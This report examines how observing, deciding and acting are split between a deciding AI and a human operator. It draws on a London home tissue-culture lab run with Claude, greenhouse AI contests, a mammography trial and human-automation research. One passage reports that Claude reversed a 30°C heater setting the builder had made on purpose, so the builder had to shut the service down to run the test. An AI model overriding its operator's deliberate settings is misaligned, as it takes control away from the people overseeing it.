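# Dividing Physical Work Between an AI and a Person: Who Observes, Who Decides and Who Acts

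## What is being divided: observing, deciding and acting

In most workplaces that use AI, a person asks for advice and then decides. Since 2025, some small laboratories, farms, shops and plant-growing projects have instead had an AI read the sensors and decide what to do, while a person does the manual work. In this report, "the deciding AI" means the AI in such an arrangement, and "the operator" means the person on site. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers and psychologists have studied the questions this raises about who observes, who decides, who acts and who notices mistakes, first for air traffic control and later for cockpits, power stations and cars.

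A plant tissue-culture laboratory in a London flat is about the smallest example of this arrangement. Tissue culture means growing whole plants from small pieces of a parent plant, sealed in pots of sterile nutrient gel. The builder runs the laboratory alone from one room, and a project partner, Zi, contributes from San Francisco. In TC Lab Blog's *The Plan*, the builder proposes that Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, act as "lab director". Claude would design the protocols, give step-by-step instructions, and judge the results from sensor readings and the builder's descriptions. The laboratory has no robots, so the builder would carry out the instructions.

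The equipment, described in TC Lab Blog's *Going Online* (2026), is cheap. A small sensor measures the room's temperature and humidity every 30 seconds and sends the readings to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that the builder made reachable over the internet. On 7 March 2026 the builder installed Claude on the Pi. From then on, according to TC Lab Blog's *The Agent Goes Autonomous* (2026), a script started Claude every 15 minutes to read the sensors, compare them with target ranges (20 to 25°C, 40 to 70% humidity), look at the trend and write a log entry. The builder calls this the inner loop. In the outer loop, which runs whenever there is time, the builder and a second Claude session on a laptop review the log and rewrite the instructions for the Claude on the Pi.

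TC Lab Blog's *The Camera Sees* (2026) reports an actual spend of £434.42, separate from the cost of running Claude. The first 61 cycles cost $7.42, which the builder projected to $11.67 a day. A camera later added roughly $4 a day because images are expensive for the model to process.

By the builder's account, the laboratory has not yet grown anything. A review after 17 hours found no missed cycles or wrong decisions, but Claude had nothing to control yet and only marked each reading OK or WARNING. The builder concluded that the room was not ready for cultures, because humidity had fallen below the minimum in 12.1% of readings. TC Lab Blog's *The Shelly Problem* (2026) reports that putting the heater under software control at first raised the share of readings with suitable temperature and humidity from 22.9% to 96.7%. Then the heater dried the air, and humidity stayed in range only 52%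 of the time. TC Lab Blog's *Why Plants Grow in the Dark* (2026) describes a first experiment that the builder, Zi and Claude worked out in mid-March, in which mint cuttings would spend five days in darkness at a steady 25°C, a steady 18°C, or alternating between the two. Ten days later, the builder admitted in TC Lab Blog's *The One-Line Prompt* (2026) that nobody had poured the gel. On 22 April the blog's index still listed nothing newer.

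All of this comes from the builder, who also graded Claude's work. Nobody outside the project appears to have described the laboratory. The posts openly report blunders, which makes their account of what went wrong fairly believable. But they cover only climate control and preparation, and the stage in which Claude directs while a person cuts, plants and reports back had not begun.

Even so, the work had already stopped dividing the way the builder's early slogan, "human hands, AI brain", suggests. Heating is the clearest case. In TC Lab Blog's *The Research Pivot*, the builder expected Claude to act as the thermostat, switching the radiator through a smart plug with no person involved. Once the plug arrived, the builder changed the plan. A room warms slowly, and with a check every 15 minutes, the temperature could be too high for 14 minutes before Claude detected it. TC Lab Blog's *Closing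 the Loop* (2026) explains that a short program with no AI in it reads the temperature every 30 seconds and switches the heater instead. Claude reviews that program's record every 15 minutes and can change the target or disable the program, and the builder reviews Claude. In a security check on 17 March, the builder found that the heater's controls were open to the public internet behind a guessable key, so for a while a stranger could have controlled the heater too.

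The experiment's design also came from more than one contributor, so "the AI decides" describes the process only loosely. Claude suggested a four-week culture cycle, Zi thought that was absurdly slow, and the group settled on five days.

### From a list of talents to a scale of control

The first well-known attempt to divide work between people and machines was a list of what each did better, written by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. They judged people better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating tasks, calculating, and handling many operations at once. A designer could then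 assign each task to the better performer.

The London plan seems to reverse the Fitts list. Claude takes much of the pattern recognition, the recall of the scientific literature and a good part of the judgement, and the person keeps the manual work. Price is part of the reason. The builder contrasts the £434 set-up with "million-pound robotics", and a person who is already in the flat costs nothing extra. The list also has a weakness that updating its entries would not fix, because it assumes that tasks can be reassigned without changing the rest of the job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the opposite observation, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For instance, the builder no longer reads the thermometer but now has a log of 96 entries a day to read.

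In 1978, between the list and that model, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten levels of automation in their work on remotely steered undersea vehicles. In the version that became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person agrees, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 it acts without consulting the person first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if its own program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

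The scale usefully treats control as a matter of degree, but it fits awkwardly when the AI cannot act physically. The computer performs the action from level 5 upward, so an AI that can only tell a person what to do never gets past level 4, where it recommends an action. Yet an operator who carries out every instruction without weighing it has about as little say as the person at level 10. The scale cannot distinguish this operator from one who weighs each recommendation, because it combines deciding and acting in a single measure.

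### Four stages, each with its own setting

Parasuraman and colleagues pulled them apart. Their model has four stages, which roughly follow how a person handles information:

1. Acquiring information: sensing or registering the state of things.
2. Analysing it: working out what the readings mean, including what is likely to happen next.
3. Selecting a decision: choosing among the possible actions.
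4. Carrying it out: performing the chosen action.

Each stage can be automated to any degree, from not at all to completely, regardless of how far the stage before it is automated. A photocopier that sorts pages but leaves the stapling to its user automates part of the fourth stage. A weather radar on its own automates most of the first stage and none of the third.

In London, the division of work differs from stage to stage. Acquisition is only partly automatic. The sensor reports by itself all day, but the builder took the photograph from which Claude identified the garden mint as peppermint, as TC Lab Blog's *Biology Decisions* (2026) records. When the sensor had been offline for seven hours and a software restart failed, somebody had to push a loose wire back into place. Claude does almost all the analysis. It also selects decisions within limits that the builder writes, except for the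 heater, where the 30-second program makes the small choices and Claude makes the larger ones. At the fourth stage, the plug switches the radiator and the builder does everything else.

So the same project has different settings for different tasks, and there is no single answer to how automated it is. The model is mainly useful here for showing this. It is more doubtful that it can also predict how people will behave under a given setting. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, where predictions and observations often differ. They want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations and toward the problems of real operating environments. A home laboratory is hardly a complex system in their sense, but the same caution applies, because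 the four stages describe which parts of the work a person does and are little help in predicting how attentive that person will be.

The settings can also change. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) follows the field's history as far as adaptive automation, in which the split changes during the work, for example with the operator's measured state. The London builder changed the split by hand because a slow room needed a faster loop than Claude could supply.

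### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases are common in this field. A person is *in the loop* when nothing happens until they do something, such as giving consent. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. People are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect. Human-factors researchers also use *out of the loop* to describe an operator who is still at the controls but has lost track of what the machine is doing.

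For heating, the London builder is on the loop when looking at the dashboard and out of the loop when asleep. On 10 March a housemate turned the radiator off using the switch on the radiator itself, and the thermostat program kept recording the heater as on for about ten hours while the room cooled by nearly three degrees. The builder later found the explanation in the logs. There were no plants in the room to be harmed, and the temperature never fell below 20°C.

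The builder will necessarily be in the loop for the culture work, because someone has to place each cutting in the gel by hand. This is a safeguard in one respect, since the builder can always decline to act. But being in the loop describes only where a person sits in the process, and someone can carry out every action at the fourth stage without contributing to the decisions at the third.

### Three ways to fill the stages

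In ordinary decision support, the person makes the choice. For example, a program suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor accepts or rejects it, then treats the patient. Other projects let the AI act directly. In dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, Claude runs the lamp, heat mat, fan and water pump for a plant called Sol. In the third arrangement, which the London builder planned for the cultures, the AI decides and the person acts.

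| Stage | Ordinary decision support | AI with its own pumps and heaters | AI decides, person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Person and instruments | Sensors and cameras | Sensors, cameras and the operator's reports |
| Analysing it | AI, with the person | AI | AI |
| Selecting a decision | Person, with the AI's advice | AI | AI, sometimes subject to an approver |
| Carrying it out | Person | Machines that the AI controls | Operator |
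| Example | Doctor with a diagnostic program | Sol, the tomato plant | Culture work as planned in London |

An approver, in the third column, is a person who must consent to a decision before it takes effect. The approver may be the operator or someone else.

Real projects combine arrangements from different columns. The London heater belongs mostly in the middle column and the cultures in the last, so the laboratory's good temperature record is evidence about the middle column. It shows that a cheap sensor, a simple program and periodic review by an AI can hold a room between 20 and 25°C, but not how well a novice carries out an AI's instructions with a scalpel.

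Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, draws the same contrast between the "centaur", in which the human is in control, and the "reverse centaur", in which the AI drives the interaction. The third arrangement is a reverse centaur because the AI decides and the person acts. Weiss writes only about the centaur, as does much practical advice on working with AI, so such advice needs checking before anyone applies it to the third arrangement.

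Research on vehicles also transfers only partly. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether driver and automation should steer together or take turns. Both options require that either one be able to steer. In the laboratory, Claude cannot pick up the scalpel when the operator is clumsy or absent, and an operator new to the craft cannot easily take over designing the protocol. So they work in series, each depending on a step that only the other is equipped to perform.

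### One person, three jobs

The problem with the third arrangement is that it tends to give one person three jobs. The operator does the physical work for the AI and is also one of its sources of information, and the only source for some facts. In a small project, the operator also oversees the AI, because there is nobody else to do it.

The plant hormones for the London cultures need storage at 2 to 8°C, but they spent 36 hours on a warm radiator and then went into a fridge running at 12°C. No sensor monitored the bottles, so Claude could learn of this only from the builder. The builder did record it, and noted that if the first cultures responded weakly, damaged hormones should be suspected before the protocol. If a more embarrassed or forgetful operator had kept quiet, Claude would have seen weak growth, had no reason to doubt the hormones, and quite possibly changed a recipe that had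 nothing wrong with it.

Oversight has the same dependence. An overseer needs a basis for judging the AI's decision that does not come from the AI, and the AI likewise needs a basis for judging the operator's work that does not come from the operator. If Claude concludes from the builder's description that a culture is healthy, and the builder then checks that conclusion against the same impression that produced the description, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the culture is healthy. The builder is also judging their own laboratory work. They had warned against this in a different project, an AI program that answers sales enquiries: "The entity that acts should not be the entity that judges." The remedy in that project was a second, read-only AI to audit the first.

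Expertise would help, but the London builder had never done tissue culture. Weiss limits his patterns to users who are experts in their field and can assess the quality of what the AI produces, and states that the patterns do not directly apply to novices. Claude raised this inexperience when the builder proposed a far more ambitious programme, pointing out that beginners normally lose 80 to 90% of their cultures to contamination and that even trained technicians misjudge how the tissue looks. An operator who learned from the AI what a healthy culture looks like is poorly placed to tell the AI that it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice (or its silence) against other available evidence, can add to this problem.

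A person and an AI can also conflict over who has authority. In March the builder set the target temperature to 30°C to prove that the heater worked. Within 60 seconds Claude, on its monitoring cycle, classed the setting as dangerous and reversed it. The builder prevailed by stopping the Claude service, running the test for ten minutes and restarting the service. Both acted sensibly. With cultures in the room, a 30°C setting might well have been a slip, and Claude could not tell from the settings file whether it was an overseer's order or an operator's mistake.

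Some of the load can go elsewhere, and the London posts give two small examples. After moving the camera to a better angle, the builder compared 13 consecutive photographs of a thermometer display with what Claude had logged from them, and all 13 matched. This was a real check because the photographs were independent of both Claude's reading and the builder's memory. The other example came from Zi, who neither did the physical work nor regularly oversaw it. Looking over the temperature chart from San Francisco, Zi did not believe that a room could keep cooling with the heater on. The builder already knew about the housemate by then, but Zi realised that the smart plug could report how much power the radiator was drawing, and the project has stored that figure every 30 seconds since.

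Both checks concerned the air in the room, which instruments measure well. Those measurements don't show whether the operator sterilised the blade, cut the stem in the right place or left a pot open too long, and contamination takes days to appear. For those steps, the AI and anyone who wants to check it have to rely on the operator's account.

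## Deciding which tasks go to the AI and which to the person

Before a project works out how an AI could check that the operator sterilised a blade, it has to settle whether the AI should be judging that step at all. The London builder settled such questions one at a time, as they came up. A project can settle most of them beforehand:

1. List the tasks.
2. Split each task into the four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.
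3. Score each stage on five questions. Who has the information? Who is more accurate? What is the time to harm, meaning how long the physical process can go without the needed action before damage occurs? Can anyone undo a mistake? Must somebody answer for the result?
4. Assign each stage to the AI, the operator, an approver or a simple automatic device such as a thermostat.

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole. There is evidence on some of its questions, and more on accuracy than on the rest.

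A project that lists its tasks too narrowly can do them well and still earn less than others, as a farm trial in Nebraska shows. In *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?*, Walters (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln entered ChatGPT-4o in TAPS, a competition in which experienced farmers manage similar plots. The researchers gave the model soil conditions, weather information and past results, and it made recommendations for the whole crop cycle. The plot's yield ranked in the top third and was statistically higher than the average farmer's. The plot was not the most profitable, partly because the decisions about selling the grain were rather simple, and the AI did not make them. A task list that said only "grow the crop" would leave those decisions out. The result should be read with some caution, because Walters reports on a single AI-managed plot and the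 researchers occasionally adjusted the model's advice.

The list should also include rare events, such as a fire, and the small chores that the arrangement creates, such as telling the AI that somebody has moved the pots. If two parts of a task would get different answers to the five questions, they belong on separate lines.

The scores can be words instead of numbers. Adding up numerical scores would be a mistake, because some answers are enough on their own to decide whether the AI or the person gets the task, and in a total, a high score for accuracy could outweigh a time to harm of thirty seconds.

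### Who has the information

The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a contest run by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, is the closest thing to a large test of an AI that makes decisions while people handle the plants. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (2025) reports on the fourth edition, in which six algorithms each grew dwarf cherry tomatoes in a 96-square-metre compartment in the autumn of 2024. The teams never visited the plants, and they could not change their software from mid-September until harvest. The algorithms controlled heating, ventilation, lamps, screens, carbon dioxide and irrigation directly. To have the pots moved further apart or the crop harvested, an algorithm sent a message to the greenhouse staff, who did the work by hand.

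All six compartments made a profit under the contest's rules, which left out several real costs, including harvest labour. The algorithms were weakest at choosing the harvest date. The organisers later calculated that every compartment should have been ready for harvest 5 to 11 days earlier, and that the right date would have raised profit by 17% for the winning team and 50% for the runner-up. Part of the delay may have been caution, since the rules made plants worthless if less than a third of the fruit was red. But the camera also hung above the crop, so leaves hid the lower fruit, which a person could have checked by lifting them. No human grower ran a compartment for comparison, so it is unknown whether the staff would have picked better dates.

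The staff also had information that the algorithms could not receive. The winning algorithm kept its plants crowded until 20 October, by which time they had grown into one another and were hard to separate. The profit formula included a cost for each spacing step but did not account for how difficult the step was. Whiteflies appeared in another compartment, where the algorithm received no data from pest inspections. Its team therefore moved the harvest date by about ten days, although the organisers' pest experts did not think the infestation risky.

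One team, Trigger, based its irrigation on the weight of some pots and had given instructions for how many pots should stand on the scale at each spacing. The set-up still led the algorithm to mistakenly stop watering completely until the team intervened. The algorithm's watering and the staff's spacing may look like separate tasks, but both affected the reading on the scale. After assigning tasks one by one, a project should go through the list again and check whose work changes what the AI's sensors measure.

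Sometimes it is easier to give the AI missing information than to give the task to a person. The Nebraska plot used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and Walters lists irrigation costs and live weather forecasts among the missing data. An AI without a price for water has little basis for economising on it, and supplying that price is a smaller change than handing irrigation back to the farmer.

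### Who is more accurate

An earlier edition of the greenhouse contest did include human growers. In *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020) describe a six-month cherry tomato trial in which five teams used AI to run their compartments remotely and Dutch growers ran a sixth. Every week, staff measured ten sample plants in each compartment, entered the figures on a tablet, and pruned according to the teams' instructions. The growers made a net profit of €3.10 per square metre, while the five teams made €6.86, €6.27, €3.59, €3.35 and €3.19.

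Each team had only one compartment, so a gap of nine cents between two compartments could easily be chance. The two large gaps are more persuasive. The growers had one of the highest yields but lost on costs. They used 33 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with the winner's 12.9, and they doubled the number of stems late in the season, which gave them the highest labour bill. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of the first edition, a four-month cucumber crop. In that edition, the winning algorithm beat the growers by 6% on yield and 17% on profit.

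The tomato result is weak evidence for letting an algorithm run a greenhouse alone, because it compares growers with experts who had algorithms. Hemming and colleagues concluded that no team in the challenge's second edition achieved fully autonomous control, and that all of them kept people involved in decisions. Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* nevertheless describes the crops from earlier editions as grown autonomously.

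A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that a person and an AI should not share every decision. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern: working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI on their own, and often made them worse where the AI was better. The likely reason is that a person has to know when to overrule the AI, and somebody who is worse at the task is usually worse at knowing that too, though Tang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Adding a human check to a stage that the AI does better may therefore reduce accuracy. There can still be good reasons to add one, such as information that only the person has or a need for somebody to answer for the decision.

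A great deal depends on how the AI and the person share the work. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists with detection. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is the usual practice.

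*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost all of the 105,934 women randomly assigned to the two groups. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin, so the trial showed that the AI-supported method was not unacceptably worse on this measure. It did not show the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, because the confidence interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference.

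Other measures did improve. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a statistically significant difference. Both methods cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

A plant laboratory could borrow the method by having a second person inspect only the jars that the AI scores as most suspicious. It could not assume the same results, because a radiologist looked at even the lowest-risk mammograms, and neither a beginner nor a general-purpose model looking at a photograph of a jar has a comparable record of accuracy. A project has to test whether the AI or the person is more accurate on its own cases, and test again when it changes models. The Nebraska researchers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their results are little evidence of whether a 2026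 model would do better or worse.

### Time to harm, reversibility and responsibility

Time to harm matters only in comparison with the time the whole arrangement takes to respond. Suppose an AI checks a room every 15 minutes, the operator may take up to two hours to see a message, the journey to the room takes 30 minutes and the job takes 10. In the worst case, the job is finished 2 hours and 55 minutes after the problem starts. Any task with a shorter time to harm needs an automatic device on site, however good the AI's judgement is.

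When an action is permanent, it can help to take a reversible step first. For example, discarding a plant can be split into isolating it and throwing it away. Because isolation can be undone, it can happen quickly on weak evidence, while throwing the plant away waits for better evidence.

The question of who must answer for a result can override the other four. Some decisions need a named person's consent because of the law, the money or the danger involved, even if the AI would choose better. The table should then list that person by name, rather than "the team", so that others know whom to call.

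### Letting the AI decide when to call a person

Everything so far assumes that people divide the work in advance. In the Human Tool framework, which Tang and colleagues published in February 2026, the AI does the dividing as it goes along. AI models already call outside programs, such as a calculator or a flight database, through standard interfaces, and the framework presents a person to the AI in a similar form. The AI breaks a job into smaller and smaller parts and decides for each part whether to do it itself or call the person. It calls the person under any of three conditions:

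- *Capability*: the part needs something the person does better, such as creative work, difficult judgement or physical interaction with the world.
- *Information*: the person knows something the AI cannot get at, such as a private constraint, a preference or specialist knowledge.
- *Authority*: the decision needs a person's permission or responsibility, for reasons of safety, privacy or ethics.

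Tang and colleagues tested the framework on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two comparable 15-minute jobs, one with the framework and one with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same software tools. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with the framework and 72.7% with the chat assistant. A language model gave the stories 68.4 with the framework and 58.6 without it, and twenty independent human raters also preferred the framework stories more often. Writers reported less mental effort with the framework. Travel planners did too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

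These gains are sizeable for a small change, but the sample was small, and the paper reports only the significant results from its many measures. Some participants also said they felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance. More importantly for anyone with a plant room, the experiment didn't test physical work, even though the definition of capability includes it.

That may explain why the three conditions, which cover accuracy, information and responsibility fairly well, omit time to harm and reversibility. Neither matters much to a holiday itinerary that nobody has booked. The framework also estimates each person's abilities from a questionnaire that the person fills in, so a beginner who overrates their ability to recognise mould will be asked to judge it.

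Authority is the condition least suited to being judged on the spot. If the AI wrongly concludes that a purchase needs no permission, it won't ask, and the person who would have refused will never hear about it. It seems safer for people to write down in advance which decisions need consent, and to let the AI use its judgment about capability and information.

### A plant room with six tasks

An invented example shows how the scoring works. A room holds potted herbs and sealed jars of plant cultures. The deciding AI receives readings from a temperature sensor and from a scale under one tray of pots, and an hourly photograph of the shelves. The operator comes in every morning. The owner works elsewhere and answers messages within a day. The times to harm are guesses, which a real project would also have to make and then correct.

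The scores for the third stage, where somebody selects a decision, look like this:

| Task | Who has the information | Who is more accurate | Time to harm | Can anyone undo it? | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering | Scale; operator, for blocked or dry pots | Probably the AI | 2 days | Mostly | No one in particular |
| Temperature | Sensor | Thermostat for switching, AI for the target | 2 hours | Yes, if caught early | No one in particular |
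| Moving plants | Operator, with some help from the camera | Unknown | 1 week | Yes, until the plants tangle | No one in particular |
| Discarding a contaminated batch | Operator at the shelf; camera, partly | Unknown | 2 days, if mould spreads | No | Owner |
| Buying chemicals | AI for stock and use; owner for the budget | AI for quantities | 2 weeks | Partly | Owner |
| Responding to smoke | Alarm and anyone present | Alarm and anyone present | Minutes or less | No | Owner |

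The contaminated batch is the hardest case. At the first stage, the hourly photograph covers the whole shelf but shows each jar from only one side, while the operator can pick a jar up and turn it, so the AI and the operator should both look. At the second stage, nobody knows which of them is better at telling mould from harmless residue, so it makes sense to let either raise the alarm. At the third stage, waiting could infect the neighbouring jars, but throwing the batch away can't be undone and could destroy a month's healthy work. The decision can therefore be split. Either the AI or the operator can have the batch isolated at the next morning's visit, well within two days, and the owner then decides whether to throw it away. At the fourth stage, the operator does both the isolating and any throwing away, because nobody else is in the room.

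Temperature control is easier to assign. Harm occurs after two hours and the operator might be almost a day away, so a thermostat has to do the switching, as it does in London. Smoke is easier still, because an AI that reads one photograph an hour can't add anything useful to an alarm, and an operator who stops to ask it for instructions loses time.

| Task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
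|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering | Scale; operator reports dry pots and the number on the scale | AI | AI, up to a daily limit | Operator |
| Temperature | Sensor | Thermostat; AI reviews the trend | Thermostat switches; AI sets the target within fixed limits | Heater |
| Moving plants | Operator and camera | AI and operator | AI proposes a date; operator can bring it forward | Operator |
| Isolating a suspect batch | Camera and operator | AI or operator | AI or operator | Operator |
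| Throwing the batch away | Operator takes close photographs | AI and owner | Owner | Operator |
| Buying chemicals | Operator counts the stock | AI drafts the order | Owner | Owner |
| Responding to smoke | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm cuts the power; anyone present leaves | Person present, or else the owner, calls the fire service |

Two entries come from the greenhouse contest. The operator reports how many pots are on the scale because a wrong count could stop the watering. The operator can also bring a planned move forward, because the person who has to separate the plants will be the first to notice them starting to tangle.

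The AI decides alone only on watering and, within limits, on temperature. For other tasks, it shares the decision, proposes one or has no part. Different guesses would change this division. For example, if the owner's records showed that the AI recognised mould far better than either person, the only reason to consult the owner would be the owner's responsibility for the batch. For a cheap batch, that might not justify the delay.

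### What the operator loses when the AI chooses

The five questions are about who would do each stage best on a normal day. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined what happens to people when something unusual happens. They pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within a stage, or if it also took over a later one. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1.

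Onnasch and colleagues found that performance in routine work rose with the degree of automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. But when the automation failed and people had to take the task back, performance was worse the more automation there had been, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments. People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29), although the experiments disagreed.

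The drop was steepest where automation went from helping people understand the situation to helping them choose an action. In the six experiments that made this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. An AI that decides while a person acts is past that point. However, the −0.90 seems to average only two of the six experiments, judging by the values listed for each. All these correlations also measure how consistently results went up or down, not by how much. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex workplaces such as control rooms, doubt that the ranking method can support any conclusions about the effects of automation.

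Onnasch and colleagues explain the boundary by arguing that people understand a situation better when they select the actions themselves, and lose some of that understanding when the machine selects them. If so, the trade-off still applies to an operator who does all the physical work, because carrying out the actions does little to prevent this loss. For example, an operator could pour exactly 200 millilitres into every pot for six months without knowing why that amount was chosen.

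But doing the physical work must preserve some of a person's knowledge and skill. Most of the experiments used students in simulations, who saw the process only through a display. The operator in a plant room handles the plants every morning, feels which pots are light and sees which leaves have curled. They also keep the manual skills that people lose when a machine does the job. If the AI went down, this operator would still know how to water and would have a fair idea of the plants' condition, but would lack practice in deciding how much water to give. A beginner may never have had that practice, in which case the AI has taken away the chance to learn a skill more than it has eroded one.

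So the trade-off probably applies to choosing and much less to noticing or handling. This is a prediction from experiments on other kinds of work, and nobody seems to have tested it on operators like these. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people keep some part in both choosing and carrying out actions where taking over after a failure is a serious concern. To stay in practice, the operator could decide the watering alone one day a week, before seeing the AI's figure. If the AI is the better judge, that day's watering will be slightly worse.

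The practice is worth that drawback for decisions where a delay would soon cause harm. In the invented room, an order for chemicals can wait two weeks for the AI to come back, and the thermostat keeps the temperature steady in the meantime. The pots can go only two days without harm, so the operator most needs to be able to decide about watering without help.

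## Making sure the AI's picture of the physical situation is right

An AI that is good at choosing how much water to give will still choose badly if it is wrong about how dry the soil is. Because it can't touch the soil, it relies on sensor readings, camera images and what the operator tells it, and any of these can be wrong while looking normal.

The London builder wrote in *First Light* (2026) that reliable data had to come before trusting an AI with decisions. The builder wrote this on the day the laboratory's sensor produced its first reading, and found five days later that Claude had been working from the wrong data.

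### A database fault that could hide a cold room

TC Lab Blog describes how the builder found the fault while reviewing Claude's log. Claude had asked for the past hour of readings and reported receiving 497. The sensor takes a reading every 30 seconds, so an hour should give about 120. At that rate, 497 readings cover a little over four hours.

The cause was one line in the program that fetched recent readings from the database. The program stored each time with a T between the date and the hour, as in 2026-03-07T05:00:00, but that line used a space. The database compared the two as text, and T sorts after a space, so every reading from the same date as the cut-off counted as later than the cut-off. A request for "the past hour" therefore covered everything since midnight. The readings themselves were correct, and no error message appeared. The fault had been there since the builder first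 wrote the program. After a one-line repair, the same request returned 120 readings.

Claude worked out the trend by comparing the first reading with the last. Suppose the room was at 22°C at midnight, warmed to 24°C by the afternoon, and then lost two degrees in an hour because somebody opened a window. The first and last readings would both be 22°C, so Claude would log the temperature as stable while the room was cooling fast. Nothing like this seems to have happened in London. The builder's review found no wrong decisions, which is believable because marking a reading OK or WARNING depends mostly on the latest value.

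The fault showed in the number of readings Claude received. When the list was unexpectedly long, Claude extracted the two readings it needed, which the builder praised as good behaviour. This was efficient, but Claude didn't ask why there were four times too many readings. The builder noticed the excess because they knew what the count should be.

### How sensors, cameras and operators mislead

A stuck sensor keeps sending the same value, which in a well-controlled room looks like stable conditions. Real readings usually vary in the last digit, so a long run of identical values is suspicious. Drift is harder to spot, because the readings still rise and fall naturally while moving slowly away from the true value. A humidity sensor that gains half a percentage point a week will read 13 points too high after six months.

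A sensor can also work perfectly but measure something other than what the AI needs to know. In *An Agentic Home Bioreactor*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes a vessel for growing algae that Claude can operate through a Raspberry Pi, intended to run while its owner is at work. It has temperature, gas and optical sensors. An example program uses the liquid's optical density, roughly its cloudiness, as a sign of growth, and replaces 20 millilitres of liquid whenever the reading passes 0.6. But bacteria would also raise the reading, and a film on the sensor's window might too. The optical reading alone doesn't show whether the cause is algae, bacteria or a film.

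Taking more measurements doesn't necessarily help. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay about AI-run instruments, describes how the company Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 doses of liquid from a pipetting robot to assess the robot's precision. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the sample plates. The team's corrections included dispensing the doses in random order so that their order would not distort the comparison. A plant project could do something similar by occasionally swapping the pots at the ends of a shelf with those in the middle.

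A camera captures only one side of an object. The builder in TC Lab Blog expected spotting contamination to be a simpler version of recognising plant diseases, a task on which an image program had scored 99.35% on 54,306 pictures. That score measures how well the program classifies what is in a picture. Mould growing behind the stem isn't in the picture, so a better program won't find it.

A camera can also be slightly out of position without anyone noticing. *Two Weeks of Camera Calibration*, a robot builder's account, describes a robot whose cameras detected their targets and which moved towards them, but small position errors added up until it failed to insert parts. In a plant room, a camera nudged sideways could make the AI confuse one pot with its neighbour. Timing can also cause confusion. The software developer Almeida notes that his camera assistant takes its pictures after the user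 has finished asking a question, so the answer may describe a different moment from the one the user had in mind. Labels on the pots and a time on every image are simple safeguards against these problems.

Operators can supply what sensors and cameras miss, but their reports can also mislead the AI. Suppose an operator sees wilting at 8 in the morning, waters the plants at noon, and types "plants wilting" at 6 in the evening. An AI that takes the time of typing as the time of the observation will conclude that the water didn't help. A vague report such as "a bit dry" leaves the AI to guess how dry. The AI's questions can also shape the answers. "Has the leaf curl improved since we raised the humidity?" suggests to the operator that an improvement is expected. It also directs attention to the leaves, so the operator may not report flies on the soil.

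### The bubbles at Genentech

The AI can misinterpret even accurate data. In 2026, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had Claude run a routine measurement of protein concentration with a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and an instrument that reads samples optically. They were testing the Model Hardware Standard, Anthropic's common interface between AI agents and physical equipment. Claude controlled the machines directly, so it needed the researchers' knowledge more than their physical help.

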